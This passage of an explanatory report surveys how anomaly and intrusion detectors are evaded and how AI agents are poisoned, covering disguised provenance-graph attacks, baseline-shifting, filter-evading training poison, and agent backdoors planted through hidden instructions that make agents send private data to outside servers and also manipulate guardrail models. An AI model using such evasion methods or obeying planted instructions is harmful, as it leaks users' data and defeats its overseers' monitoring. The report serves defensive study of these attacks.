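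For an agent, this would favour a separate baseline for each kind of work. If a shop compared refund conversations only with other refund conversations, an attacker would have less normal behaviour to imitate than if the shop pooled all its conversations. The shop would also flag more unusual but legitimate refund requests.

Changing the detectors' settings did little to stop these attacks. Goyal and colleagues varied one important setting in each of three detectors until the detector began to perform worse on undisguised data, then reused disguises built for the original settings. Every disguise succeeded except against ProvDetector with its longest paths, where 86% succeeded and ProvDetector also flagged 8% of benign graphs.

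Hiding information from the intruder helped more, but how much it helped depended on what was hidden. In a live demonstration, an intruder who could read the logs evaded StreamSpot, Unicorn and ProvDetector. Another intruder knew only that the victim used Firefox, so they imitated traces of visits to popular websites recorded on a different machine. StreamSpot and Unicorn missed this attack completely. ProvDetector raised no alarm either, but its 20 rarest paths included some of the imitation visits, so the team counted the evasion as a partial success.

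Mukherjee, Wiedemeier and colleagues (2023), in *Evading Provenance-Based ML Detectors with Adversarial System Actions*, measured the value of secrecy more systematically. Their tool, ProvNinja, replaces the rarest steps of an attack instead of burying them. It scores each step by its regularity:

regularity = times program u did r to target v ÷ times u did r to any target

If Outlook has started other programs 1,000 times and 50 of those were Excel, then Outlook starting Excel has a regularity of 0.05. ProvNinja searches for a series of more common steps that reaches the same result. To evade detectors that examine the graph's structure, it also surrounds each added program with activity typical of that program.

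The team trained its detectors on 13 months of records from an average of 86 computers. The attacker estimated regularity from DARPA's public data, which came from other machines, and could query the detector to learn when a disguise worked. ProvDetector and SIGL, two detectors that examine paths, caught an average of 91% of undisguised attacks but 34% of disguised ones. For two neural networks that examine whole graphs, the average fell from 90% to 44%. Random substitutions barely helped the attacker, so the results depended on choosing the right replacements.

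One of those neural networks received only the graph's structure, while the other also received details such as file names and network addresses. The extra details raised detection of undisguised attacks from 82% to 96%, but they didn't reliably help against disguised ones. The network with the extra details detected fewer disguised attacks than the other in the main experiment (37% versus 51%) but more in a separate comparison (51% versus 42%).

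Mukherjee and colleagues then varied what the attacker knew, using these four detectors and a fifth called ShadeWatcher. An attacker with full access to the detector and its data brought the average true-positive rate down to 34%. One who could only query the detector did nearly as well, at 41%. One who had only public data and could not query the detector brought the rate down only to 71%. Blocking queries therefore protected the detectors far more than hiding their internal workings did. But blocking queries may be hard, because, as the team points out, many commercial products install trained models on users' own devices, where a determined attacker can query them.

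The attacks also had to work on a real machine. ProvNinja generated 211 disguised attacks for two intrusion scenarios, and the team removed those that would flash windows on the screen, need missing software, trigger network alerts or otherwise fail, which left 22. People still had to choose among the replacements, check that each preserved the attack's purpose, and implement them. An outsider who poisons an agent through text faces fewer of these technical constraints, although the text still has to influence the model.

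### Scoring one process at a time

Goyal and colleagues thought detectors that classify individual nodes or edges instead of whole graphs might resist their attack. Padding elsewhere in the graph would then have little effect on the malicious process's score. Several newer detectors work this way. Flash predicts each node's type from its surroundings and raises an alarm if the prediction is wrong, as when a process has the surroundings of a file. Magic measures how far each node's embedding is from those of benign nodes.

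The argument for these detectors is that activity can be common overall but unusual in context. An intruder who attaches frequent but unrelated events to a malicious process may give it a combination of neighbours that no benign process has. Adding more such events can make the process look even more unusual.

A detector of this kind still has blind spots. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared Magic with Orthrus, which scores the interactions between nodes. Orthrus tends to miss harmful interactions of a common type, while node-based detectors such as Magic can miss a compromised process that still resembles a process. Most of the malicious items that the two detectors caught scored high on only one of them. Using both therefore catches more ordinary attacks, but an adaptive attacker would try to score low on both. The ProvNinja attack reduced the average true-positive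 rate of ShadeWatcher, which also scores individual interactions, from 94% to 42%.

Nasr, Rastogi and Tabiban (2026), in *A Context is Worth a Thousand Lies*, attacked node-level detectors directly. For each malicious node, their program, Contorter, finds a benign node of the same type, with similar surroundings, that the detector confidently accepts, and copies its interactions onto the malicious node. Contorter uses the detector's own embeddings to find the best node to imitate, the same richer representation that had made random padding ineffective.

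Contorter used two DARPA datasets, E3 and the later OpTC. The table gives average true-positive rates before and after the attack. It also gives the false-positive rate on OpTC, which the attack hardly changed.

| Detector | E3: before → after | OpTC: before → after | OpTC: false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash | 93% → 7% | 29% → 18% | under 1% |
| NodLink | 84% → 11% | 66% → 3% | 4% |
| Threatrace | 98% → 12% | 78% → 72% | 63% |
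| Magic | 100% → 2% | 75% → 61% | 44% |

All four detectors did poorly on E3, but three of them seem to have resisted the attacks better on OpTC. Nasr and colleagues attribute this partly to OpTC's more uniform normal activity, since about 80% of its benign nodes have similar surroundings and the attacker has fewer nodes to imitate. This agrees with the earlier finding about narrow baselines. OpTC also has more descriptive detail, which helps the detectors.

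The last column suggests a less encouraging explanation. Threatrace kept most of its true positives on OpTC, but it also flagged 63% of everything benign, and Magic flagged 44%. A process can hardly hide by imitating benign ones when the detector flags so many of those too, and no operator could use a detector with so many false alarms. Flash had few false alarms but missed 71% of the malicious nodes even without any disguise. Only NodLink combined a fairly high true-positive rate with few false alarms on OpTC, and Contorter evaded it almost completely.

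*A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) reports a similar problem with detectors of network traffic. Four of its 12 combinations of detector and dataset flagged no attack edges, so an evasion rate for them would have been meaningless. A low evasion rate is informative only if the detector caught attacks at a tolerable false-positive rate before anyone tried to evade it.

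Node-level detectors had looked robust because they were tested against the older kind of attack. Nasr and colleagues ran the public code for evaluating Flash's robustness, which connects malicious nodes to randomly chosen benign ones. On Cadets, an E3 dataset, Flash still detected every malicious node, but the code had not updated the nodes' descriptions to reflect their new connections. When they corrected this, Flash detected none. On Trace, another E3 dataset, even the corrected attack failed after adding 24 million edges, whereas Contorter succeeded with about 135,000. These results give some support to the argument that node-level detectors resist frequency-based padding, but the argument does not extend to padding chosen for its context.

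Secrecy helped here too. When the attacker did not know which detector was in use and could not query it, Contorter selected benign nodes only by type and number of connections. Flash's average true-positive rate was then 45%, down from 65%. But Flash caught every malicious node in Cadets and none in Trace, so a defender could not know in advance how well Flash would work.

Contorter's disguises also carried some risk for the attacker. In Cadets, it attached the same pattern to so many malicious nodes that Threatrace's false-positive rate rose from 12% to 75%. A sudden rise in alarms might alert an operator even if none of them pointed to the actual attack. On a test machine, about 81% of the added events for one attack ran successfully, but that trial did not test whether the attack would evade a detector on a live system.

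Most of these figures come from a few public datasets. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) warns that quirks in how such data were collected can give a detector shortcuts, so high scores may not reflect a better design. Near-perfect detection on E3 before an attack is therefore weak evidence about performance elsewhere. The drop in detection after the attack still shows that attackers could easily imitate what the detector had learned.

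### Defences that have faced only older attacks

The detectors that failed in the experiments by Goyal, Mukherjee and Nasr and their colleagues had all faced attacks disguised with knowledge of how those detectors work. Several other detectors have done better, but they were tested against attacks that weren't designed to evade them.

Sang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built the detector *MirGuard* specifically to resist graph manipulation. During training, they altered copies of each graph by adding or removing nodes and edges and swapping descriptions, under rules that excluded impossible events such as a file connecting directly to a network. The model learned to give altered copies of the same graph similar embeddings and unrelated graphs different ones, so it should ignore superficial changes.

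The team tested MirGuard with attacks from earlier studies at fixed rates of 10%, 20% and 50%, and measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the true-positive rate with the share of alarms that are correct. When the attack added connections between malicious and benign nodes at the 50% rate, MirGuard's F1 fell from 0.989 to 0.887. Flash's fell to 0.657, Magic's to 0.533 and Threatrace's to 0.489. MirGuard also did well when the team corrupted its training data, with an F1 of at least 0.899.

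These results show that MirGuard can resist the changes that Sang and colleagues tried. But those changes resemble the alterations used in training, and the researchers did not use MirGuard's embeddings to choose them. Nasr and colleagues used this method against four other detectors but did not test MirGuard. MirGuard's training may also create a weakness, because an attacker could exploit the changes it learns to ignore. Whether a complete attack is possible using only those changes remains untested.

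*ProvAgent* (2026) reports stable detection for a system that learns which behaviour is permissible for each identity, so borrowed activity should look out of place. The test used code released by Goyal and colleagues, which targets whole-graph detectors. An attacker who knew about ProvAgent would borrow only activity that suited the compromised program's identity, much as Contorter uses only nodes of the same type.

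Captain, the rule-based detector in *Incorporating Gradients to Rules* (2024), has an advantage in its design because it judges each event as it happens, so nothing the intruder adds afterwards can change the decision. That reasoning does not cover preparations made before the harmful event. The experiment was also an easy test, since Flash, a detector included for comparison, detected the disguised file too.

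By October 2026, attacks had evaded both learned detectors and public detection rules, according to *SoK* (2026), a review of host-based detection. The review concluded that neither approach was robust by construction in the settings researchers had evaluated. It lists R-CAID among the proposed defences, which ties embeddings to the root causes of events to try to restore the link that compression removes. Three of the four researchers behind the 2023 attack on StreamSpot and Unicorn developed R-CAID. It is the most direct answer to their own criticism, but its code is not public, and neither the MirGuard nor the Contorter experiments included it.

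## What limits any detector that flags departures from normal?

Most of the detectors described so far either failed against an attack designed to defeat them or have not been tested against one. A better detector might succeed, but some limits apply to any detector because they depend only on how much poisoned and benign items differ in the features it examines.

### How overlap caps detection

Let P(x) be the share of benign items that have features x, and Q(x) the share of poisoned items that have them. A screen flags an item with features x with probability f(x), which is 0 or 1 unless the screen decides partly at random. Its true-positive rate is the sum of f(x)Q(x) over all x, and its false-positive rate is the sum of f(x)P(x). Subtracting one from the other gives

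true-positive rate − false-positive rate = Σ f(x) [Q(x) − P(x)]

This sum is largest when the screen flags every item whose features are more common among poisoned items than benign ones, and nothing else. The sum then equals the total variation distance between P and Q, which is half the sum of |Q(x) − P(x)|. The distance is 0 if the two groups have the same mix of features and 1 if they have none in common. So for any screen,

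true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ TV(P, Q)

At a distance of 0.1 and a false-positive rate of 1%, a screen can detect at most 11% of the poison. In a store of 100,000 entries, 100 of them poisoned, it would catch at most 11 of the 100 and raise 999 false alarms. If the operator deleted everything it flagged, at least 89 poisoned entries would remain, and the poisoned share of the store would fall from 0.10% to about 0.09% at best.

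Further processing of the same features cannot raise this ceiling. However a neural network transforms x, its final decision is still some function f(x), so the bound applies. Wagner and Soto asked whether any harmful trace lies inside the accepted set. The total variation distance also measures how much poison must get through at a given false-positive rate.

Most screens will fall well short of the ceiling. A screen could reach 11% if, for example, a phrase appeared in 11% of poisoned entries and 1% of benign ones, and the entries were otherwise alike. A small difference spread across many entries is much harder to use. *MEMSAD* analyses the case where benign and poisoned scores follow bell curves of equal width. If the curves' centres are a quarter of a standard deviation apart, the total variation distance is again about 0.1, but a threshold that flags 1% of benign entries catches only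 about 2% of poisoned ones. More calibration data would help the operator place the threshold but would not move the curves apart. Catching 90% of poisoned entries at the same false-positive rate would require the centres to be about 3.6 standard deviations apart.

The best rule for flagging items depends on Q, the features of the poison, but an anomaly screen uses only the baseline and flags whatever is rare there. Suppose benign notes are spread evenly over 100 topics and all the poisoned notes are about one of them. The total variation distance is 0.99, and a defender who knew the topic could reject every poisoned note at a false-positive rate of 1%. An anomaly screen that checks topics would not single out the poisoned notes, because their topic is as common in the baseline as any other. A large distance is therefore necessary for good detection but not sufficient.

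Adding a feature can increase the distance between benign and poisoned notes but never reduce it. Suppose a forged rule sends replacements to whatever address is on the claim form. If only 2% of benign shipping notes allow delivery to an address that doesn't match the order, a screen that checks for this could catch every such forgery at a 2% false-positive rate. If 40% of benign notes allow it, the false-positive rate rises to 40% and the check is nearly useless. The limit therefore applies to a particular set of features and kind of poison. The attacker can respond to a new feature by changing the poison, so the defender should care about the smallest distance at which the poison still works.

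### Why most alarms are false when poison is rare

Even a screen with a respectable true-positive rate can produce alarms that are nearly all false. If π is the base rate, the share of alarms that are real is

π × true-positive rate ÷ [π × true-positive rate + (1 − π) × false-positive rate]

In the store with 100 poisoned entries, about 1% of the flagged entries are poisoned. If the screen caught all 100, the figure would still be only 9%, because the 999 false alarms would remain.

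*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this calculation to an imaginary office network with a few dozen users. Each day the network logs a million records and has two attempted intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records, so the base rate of intrusive records is 2 in 100,000. If a detector caught every intrusive record and raised false alarms on only 1 in 100,000 of the others, two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it caught only 70% of the intrusive records, that share would fall only to 58%. But if it raised false alarms on 1 in 1,000 of the other records, only 2% of its alarms would be real, even if it caught every intrusive record.

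Axelsson concluded that the false-positive rate is what limits an intrusion detector's usefulness. The argument depends partly on how many false alarms people will tolerate. Axelsson knew of no experiments on security staff, but research in power stations and paper mills suggested that most operators would stop trusting a device well before half of its alarms were false. An attacker can exploit this by sending harmless but unusual material until the operator ignores the alarms or turns off the screening.

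The base rates in both examples are invented, and an agent's actual rate could be higher or lower. The consequences also depend on how flagged items are handled. If a developer reviews them before they enter memory, a thousand false alarms for every eleven real ones will probably make the reviewer careless. An operator who discards them automatically may accept losing 1% of benign experience, provided that the lost entries are not the unusual cases from which the agent would have learned most. Automatic rejection therefore makes a low base rate less of a problem, but it does not change the overlap limit.

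### What pooling many items can reveal

An operator can test whether the store as a whole contains poison instead of judging entries one by one. If a share ε of the entries is poisoned, the store follows the mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ, where P is the distribution of benign entries and Q is the distribution of poisoned ones. The mixture's distance from P is only ε times the distance between P and Q, but a small difference can become detectable over many entries.

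To see how many it takes, give each item the weight Q(x)/P(x) − 1, which is positive when its features are more typical of poison. For benign items the average weight is zero and its variance is

χ² = Σ [Q(x) − P(x)]² ÷ P(x)

This is the chi-squared divergence of poison from benign data. Poisoned items have an average weight of χ², so the average over the whole store rises to εχ². Chance alone moves an average over n items by about √(χ²/n). The signal is as large as this noise when

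n = 1 ÷ (ε²χ²)

No other test can do much better. Le Cam's method, a standard technique that *MEMSAD* uses for a different bound, shows that with far fewer independent items, no test can tell a clean store from a poisoned one much better than chance.

Suppose ε is 0.001, as in the store above, and χ² is 0.04, the smallest value possible at a total variation distance of 0.1. The operator then needs about 25 million items, or 250 stores of that size, just for the signal to equal the noise. A signal three times the noise would take 225 million items.

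Concentrated poison is easier to notice. If a phrase appears in 11% of poisoned items and 1% of benign ones, χ² is about 1 and the number of items required falls to roughly a million. If all the poison is about one of 100 equally common topics, χ² is 99 and about 10,000 items are enough. A store of 100,000 notes would normally have about 1,000 on that topic, give or take 32, so 100 extra would stand out. The operator would know which topic to investigate but not which of its roughly 1,100 notes to delete.

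The calculation also assumes that P is known exactly and never changes, which favors the defender. With a distance of 0.1 and a poisoned share of 0.1%, the whole store differs from benign data by a total variation distance of only 0.0001. A new product, a holiday or a change in the returns policy could easily shift ordinary conversations by more than that, so finding a difference would give the operator no reason to blame an attacker.

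Pooling by source is more promising, since an attacker may submit many entries through one account. If everything from that account is poison, ε is 1 within the account, and the signal equals the noise after about 25 entries instead of 25 million. The operator also learns which entries to remove. An attacker can avoid this by spreading a few entries to each of many accounts, but this takes more work, and the operator can make new accounts harder to create. Pooling helps because it uses the entry's source, a feature that the original screen ignored.

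### How accepted poison moves the baseline

If the screen updates its baseline from the experience it accepts, an attacker can also shift the boundary of normal behaviour step by step.

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how many points an attacker must submit to make one simple screen accept a target it would initially reject. The screen averages n benign points to find a centre, or centroid, accepts any new point within a distance r of it, and updates the centre after each accepted point. If the target lies a distance D outside the boundary, the attacker's fastest strategy is to submit points on the boundary in the direction of the target, because the screen accepts each one and each pulls the centre as far as possible.

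If the screen keeps all its data, the first point moves the centre by about r/n, but later ones count for less because the average includes more points. After i attack points, the centre has moved about r ln(1 + i/n). Setting this equal to D gives

i ≈ n(e^(D/r) − 1)

A screen that never forgets becomes slow to adapt, so designers often limit the baseline to a window of fixed size. If the screen removes a point at the current average each time it adds a new one, every attack point moves the centre by the full r/n, and

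i ≈ nD/r

If the detector starts with 1,000 points and the target lies three radii outside the boundary, the attacker needs about 19,000 points in the first case and 3,000 in the second. Removing the oldest point or a random one gives the attacker essentially the same advantage as removing an average one.

Kloft and Laskov also tried replacing the existing point nearest to each new one, which might help preserve the baseline's variety. In simulations, the attack's progress was still proportional to the number of attack points, and in high-dimensional data the attack was faster than when the screen removed average points. This matters for agents because text embeddings typically have hundreds of dimensions.

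The number of attack points needed grows exponentially with the target's distance if the screen keeps all its data, and linearly if it uses a window. The difference is large at three radii but negligible for a target just outside the boundary. Kloft and Laskov tested 20 kinds of attack on web servers, using 2,950 real benign requests for comparison, and the most distant attack was only 0.18 radii outside the boundary. At that distance, with 1,000 initial points, the formulas give about 196 attack points if the screen keeps everything and 179 if it uses a window, so keeping all the data would hardly have helped. In their own test, with a baseline of 250 requests and nearest-point replacement, an attacker with full control of the incoming data had to overwrite at most 35% of the baseline.

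Honest traffic offers better protection because it keeps pulling the centre back. Suppose the attacker supplies a share ν of new items and the screen accepts every honest one. On average, each new item pushes the centre toward the target by νr/n, while honest items pull it back by (1 − ν)/n times the distance it has already moved. The two balance when that distance is

r × ν ÷ (1 − ν)

An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the centre by an average of only about 0.053 radii, however long the attack lasts. That was too little for any of the 20 attacks, which by Kloft and Laskov's calculation needed between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. They simulated an attack predicted to need 15.2%, and it failed at 14% but succeeded at 16%.

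The cap weakens if the boundary moves so far that the screen starts to reject honest items, because those items no longer pull the centre back. Kloft and Laskov therefore recommend that the operator monitor false alarms and, if these become too frequent, stop the updates and restore an earlier baseline. The operator can hold new data in a cache, perhaps for a day, until they have estimated the false-positive rate. For an agent, this delays learning and requires experience that the operator already trusts.

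The results also imply that narrow baselines, which made disguises harder in the provenance-graph experiments, are easier to move. A customer who starts ten conversations in a day has little influence over a baseline built from ten thousand. But if the shop keeps a separate baseline for one brand of lunchbox, and only 20 honest customers ask about it, the same ten conversations are a third of the new data, so the cap is half a radius.

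*Adversarial Anomaly Detection* derives similar estimates of the minimum number of poisoned samples an attacker needs against three other anomaly detectors, including one-class support vector machines, which learn a boundary around normal data. An operator could use such estimates to judge whether an attacker could supply that many samples.

### Slow poisoning of a network monitor

*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) studied a traffic monitor for Abilene, a backbone network that connected universities across the United States. The monitor used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few patterns that explained most of the variation in traffic, and flagged traffic that did not fit them, such as the flood of data in a denial-of-service attack.

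During the week when the monitor gathered its training data, the attacker sent junk traffic along the route of the future attack. The junk made traffic on that route more variable, so PCA came to treat large swings there as normal. With clean training data, the monitor missed 4% of attacks. Increasing traffic on the poisoned route by an average of 4% doubled that rate, and an average increase of 10% raised it to 24%. This attacker could see only the traffic at the point where the junk entered the network.

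An attacker could also exploit the weekly retraining with a strategy called Boiling Frog, which starts with very little junk and adds more each week. The monitor removes whatever it flags before retraining, but the junk it misses makes the next week's larger amount look less unusual. After three weeks of 5% increases, the attacker had a 50% chance of evading detection.

In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) also considered an attacker who knew all present and future traffic and could add junk anywhere. This attacker raised the miss rate to 38% by increasing traffic by 10%, and to more than 90% by increasing it by about 30%. They considered such knowledge unrealistic and included the case to find the limits of the attack. The larger increase in traffic might also expose the poisoning.

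Their defence, also called ANTIDOTE, replaces variance with a measure based on medians, and uses medians to set its alarm threshold too. A few extreme values can change a variance greatly but barely affect a median. The team found that poisoning had little effect on this version, and that it was almost as accurate as the original when there was no poisoning.

A similar change would help in the earlier example of memory scores, where a repair mechanism accepted poisoned records scoring 0.60 because they had pulled its threshold down from 0.70 to 0.58. If the mechanism used the median and the median absolute deviation (the typical distance from the median, rescaled to match a standard deviation), and benign scores followed a bell curve, the threshold would be about 0.65 and the mechanism would flag those records. But an attacker who knew this could aim for a score of 0.66, which the original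 threshold of 0.70 would have rejected. Robust statistics limit how far poison can move the boundary, but they don't help detect poison that falls within it.

Slow poisoning is also hard to distinguish from ordinary change. Rubinstein and colleagues had to simulate traffic that stayed stable from week to week for the Boiling Frog experiments in *ANTIDOTE*, because six months of real Abilene data changed too much for the PCA monitor to work consistently. They regarded the simulation as an easy case for the monitor, so its failure there was strong evidence against it. A learning agent's experience probably changes at least as much as the real Abilene traffic did, since the agent's behaviour changes as it learns.

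### Harmful training data that filters accept

The case for filtering training data, often called data sanitisation, is that an attacker has to submit something unusual to change the model, because poison that closely resembles clean data should have much the same effect as clean data. If that were always true, a screen could miss a lot of poison without much harm.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested this argument on linear classifiers that sort items into two classes. The attacker added poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean training data. The defender then removed the most anomalous 5% of each class and trained on the rest. The attacks had to work against each of five common filters. They raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24% on Enron emails, and a sentiment classifier's error from 12% to 29% on IMDB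 film reviews.

Some filters can miss small groups of poisoned points. One of the five removed any point that was far from its fifth-nearest neighbour. A handful of poisoned points placed close together pass this test, even if the whole group is far from everything else, because each makes the others look normal. Koh and colleagues prove that, for the classifiers they attacked and under certain conditions on the filter, an attacker can achieve any possible effect with copies of just two distinct points, one in each class, so bunching the poison together need not weaken the attack. Deleting exact duplicates would not solve the problem, since the attacker can vary the copies slightly.

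Other filters measure each point's distance from the centre of its class, and an attacker who controls 3% of the data cannot move that centre very far. The attacker instead searches inside the accepted region for the points that do the most damage, much as Wagner and Soto's program searched for harmful traces that pH would accept.

The argument for sanitisation held up on one dataset, where the task was to distinguish handwritten ones from sevens. The first of Koh and colleagues' three attacks hardly changed the error there. They cite earlier work that had proved two of the filters effective on this dataset when the poisoned share was low. The digits are easy to separate, and there were about 13,000 images with 784 pixels each. The Enron data had more features than emails (5,116 word counts for 4,137 messages), which leaves many directions in which a point can influence the classifier without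 the filter flagging it. The team suggests such differences as a possible explanation but did not establish that they were the cause.

Previously published attacks, designed without accounting for filters, all failed against the five defences, as the generic attack on StreamSpot had. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) extends the criticism of sanitisation to filters that look for outliers in a neural network's internal activations, because these filters also assume that poison lies far from clean data.

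Koh and colleagues gave their attacker the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. They also let poisoned emails be arbitrary word counts, which might not match any sentence a person would write. Poison for an agent has to be something a language model can interpret, and its author usually wants to change one behaviour rather than make the agent worse at everything, so the experiment's error rates can't be carried over to agents. The experiment still refutes the general claim that data that passes an anomaly filter must be harmless.

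### How far the comparison with intrusion detection goes

The limits from overlap, base rates and pooling apply to any kind of data. Whether attackers can get as close to those limits with an agent as they did with intrusion detectors depends on how similar the two settings are.

| Intrusion detection | Agent experience | Who gains from the change |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful system calls | A claim or instruction that changes later behaviour | Attacker: one ordinary sentence may be enough |
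| Semantic no-ops | True or routine text around the harmful part | Attacker, unless a summary drops the padding |
| Intruder chooses each call | Model decides what to write down | Defender |
| Harm during the monitored run | Harm after retrieval or training | Defender: more can go wrong for the attacker |
| Baseline from a program's normal runs | Baseline from past conversations and notes | Attacker, if strangers contribute to it |
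| Monitor observes the program's calls | Operator decides what to store and in what form | Defender |

An attacker has far more harmless padding to choose from in language than in system calls. A customer can surround a false claim with any number of true sentences about lids and delivery dates, and can phrase the claim itself in countless ways. The attacker also has less abnormal behavior to hide afterward. Wagner and Soto point out that a program may behave abnormally when it resumes after the harmful calls, and suggest that an intruder might make it crash as if from an ordinary bug. A conversation that plants a false claim can end normally, with the customer thanking the agent.

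An attacker who wants to plant a particular memory entry has to predict how the model will summarise a conversation, because the summary may omit the false claim, the padding meant to disguise it, or both. Padding that the summary omits can't disguise the claim from a screen that examines summaries, though it still works against one that examines the full conversation.

Summarising can also help the attacker. It may turn a clumsy paragraph from a suspicious web page into a neat sentence in the agent's own style, which a screen based on writing style would not flag. The operator could keep the original text and its source alongside the summary and screen all three. The extra features can only raise the overlap ceiling, but each one needs a good baseline.

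The attacker also needs the memory entry to be retrieved, which limits where they can place it. The basic score in *MEMSAD* measures the same closeness to queries that retrieval uses to rank entries, so gradually changing an entry to lower its score also lowers its rank in the search results.

The constraint works only if a poisoned entry must be closer to queries than good benign entries are. *MEMSAD*'s guarantee requires the poisoned entry to be closer than the closest benign reference entry by a set margin. If the shop already has helpful notes that closely match its customers' questions, a poisoned note can be just as relevant without being any closer. The scores then overlap, and no threshold separates poisoned notes from benign ones. The guarantee also assumes that embeddings change smoothly, but an attacker can replace whole words.

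An intruder may also finish the damage before anyone reads the alarm, whereas a poisoned note can sit unused for weeks. During those weeks, the operator can screen it again with new features or compare it with later evidence, such as complaints about missing parcels. The delay is less useful once the agent has trained on the note.

The defender's greatest advantage is control over what the agent stores. A system-call monitor has to let a program make the calls it needs, but an operator can decide that the agent will never store shipping rules learned from outside web pages, or that it will store only an order number, a product and an outcome chosen from a list. This removes many places where an attacker could hide an instruction, though the agent also loses some useful experience. The restriction changes both P and Q, so a distance measured beforehand no longer indicates how well the screen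 can work.

The overlap and base-rate limits also do not apply to a defence that does not need to recognise poison. For example, if the software that issues replacements always checks the delivery address against the original order, no parcels go to the attacker even if the forged shipping rule remains in memory undetected.

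## Can filters find poisoned trajectories before an agent is trained on them?

Deleting a poisoned trajectory does not help once an agent has trained on it, so the last easy opportunity to remove it is just before fine-tuning. A filter at that point can examine whole trajectories and compare thousands of them, and it can run slowly because no user is waiting for a response.

### Three ways to plant a backdoor

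In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested how easily an attacker could plant a backdoor in an agent through its training. The attacker wanted the agent to send private information to an outside server whenever something it read contained a trigger, and to work normally otherwise.

They considered three ways an attacker could plant a backdoor. The attacker could supply some of the training trajectories directly, publish a base model that already contains the backdoor, or control a web page or tool that a "teacher" agent uses while it collects trajectories for training a smaller agent. In the third method, called environment poisoning, hidden instructions in the page or tool induce the teacher to perform the harmful act, and the developer records it as a demonstration. This attacker needs no access to the training data and closely resembles the outsider whom Dash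 and colleagues consider.

The team used the benchmarks τ-Bench, which simulates customer service with tools in a shop and at an airline, and WebArena, in which agents carry out tasks on websites. For direct poisoning, they added poisoned samples to 4,000 clean samples from the shop or 45,000 from the websites. In the shop, 40 poisoned samples had no effect and 80 produced an attack success rate of 1%, but 100 (2.5% of the data) raised it to 97%. On the websites, 225 poisoned samples were the fewest that had any effect, and 454 (1%) raised the rate to 99%.

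Environment poisoning affected 5% of the shop data and 2.3% of the web data, with attack success rates of 100% and 92%, respectively. Because the hidden instructions also served as the trigger, the team checked how often the smaller agents obeyed them before fine-tuning. They did so 17% and 41% of the time, so training made them obey much more reliably. The web data had also passed a quality check, in which language models assigned a goal to each trajectory and kept those that made sense. A poisoned trajectory can pass such a check if it also does the assigned job.

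### What four guardrail models caught

Guardrail models are language models that flag unsafe text. Boisvert and colleagues ran four of them over the training data without adapting them to it. Each cell in the table gives the true-positive rate, then the false-positive rate.

| Guardrail | Web, direct | Web, environment | Shop, direct | Shop, environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.9% | 0% / 0.9% |
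| AprielGuard | 3.2% / 0.6% | 69.3% / 0% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% / 0.8% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.2% | 0% / 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% / 9.3% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 20.8% / 50.3% |

AprielGuard did well in one case, catching 69.3% of the environment-poisoned web samples without flagging any benign ones. But it missed about 380 of the 1,242 poisoned samples. In the direct-poisoning experiment, 225 poisoned samples had some effect and 454 made the attack almost certain to succeed, so the 380 would probably have been enough for at least a partial backdoor. The team did not retrain an agent on the filtered data to confirm this, and those two counts came from a different kind of poison.

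In the shop, GPT-OSS-Safeguard caught more environment poison than any other filter but still missed 158 of 200 samples, and 100 had been enough in the direct-poisoning experiment. It also flagged half of the benign data, apparently because customer-service conversations contain addresses and card details. Its true-positive rate may understate its practical effect, since the team counted a detection only if the model flagged the correct turn. An operator who discarded every trajectory with any flagged turn might have removed about half of the poison and half of the good data, leaving roughly 100 poisoned samples.

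Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard detected none of the trajectories poisoned through the environment. Boisvert and colleagues attribute this to the hidden instructions, which manipulated the guardrails as well as the teacher. A language-model filter has to read the attacker's text, which gives the attacker a way to influence the filter.

### Unsuitable filters or indistinguishable poison?

The guardrails may have failed because they weren't built for this task, or because the poison was too similar to benign data for any filter to separate the two. The experiment supports only the first explanation, because it tested four ready-made products, none of which had a baseline of normal trajectories from the shop or the websites.

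AprielGuard's one success is direct evidence against the second explanation for the environment-poisoned web data. Under the overlap bound, a filter can reach a 69% true-positive rate with no false positives only if the poisoned and benign data differ substantially, so the other three guardrails missed a detectable difference. The poisoned shop trajectories were also obviously unusual, because a customer-service agent was sending a customer's details to an outside server. A simple rule about where data may go might have caught them all, but the team did not test one.

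Detectors trained on agent behaviour can do much better when the poison is conspicuous. Sanna (2025), in *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, collected 1,198 execution traces, half with active backdoors, from agents running on six language models. The detectors used 51 features, including timing, the order of actions and the amount of data passing through each step. They classified 92.7% of traces correctly when training and test traces came from the same model.

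Sanna accepted a backdoored trace only if at least two features differed from the benign average by more than one standard deviation, and excluded attackers who try to evade the detector. The result shows that a suitable detector can find poison that stands out on the features it measures, but not how many attacks would stand out. Accuracy also fell to 49.2%, no better than guessing, on traces from a different language model. Training on traces from all six models and including the source model of each trace as an input brought accuracy back to 90.6%. An operator who changes the model behind an agent may therefore need a new baseline, even if the agent's work stays the same.

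Watch the Weights, a defence against backdoored base models, performed badly when Boisvert and colleagues tested it with an unsuitable baseline. The defence finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights, measures the range of the model's internal activity along them on clean data as a baseline, and flags tasks outside that range. It caught every attack but also flagged 97% of benign airline tasks and all benign web tasks. The airline baseline came mostly from a general collection of tool-use examples, so ordinary airline tasks fell outside the normal range.

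Attackers can also avoid strange triggers, which might stand out. In the web experiments, a trigger written as natural text had an attack success rate of 98% when 5% of the data was poisoned. A random string of the same length had a rate of only 8%, presumably because it was harder for the model to learn.

### Poison that had already passed the filter

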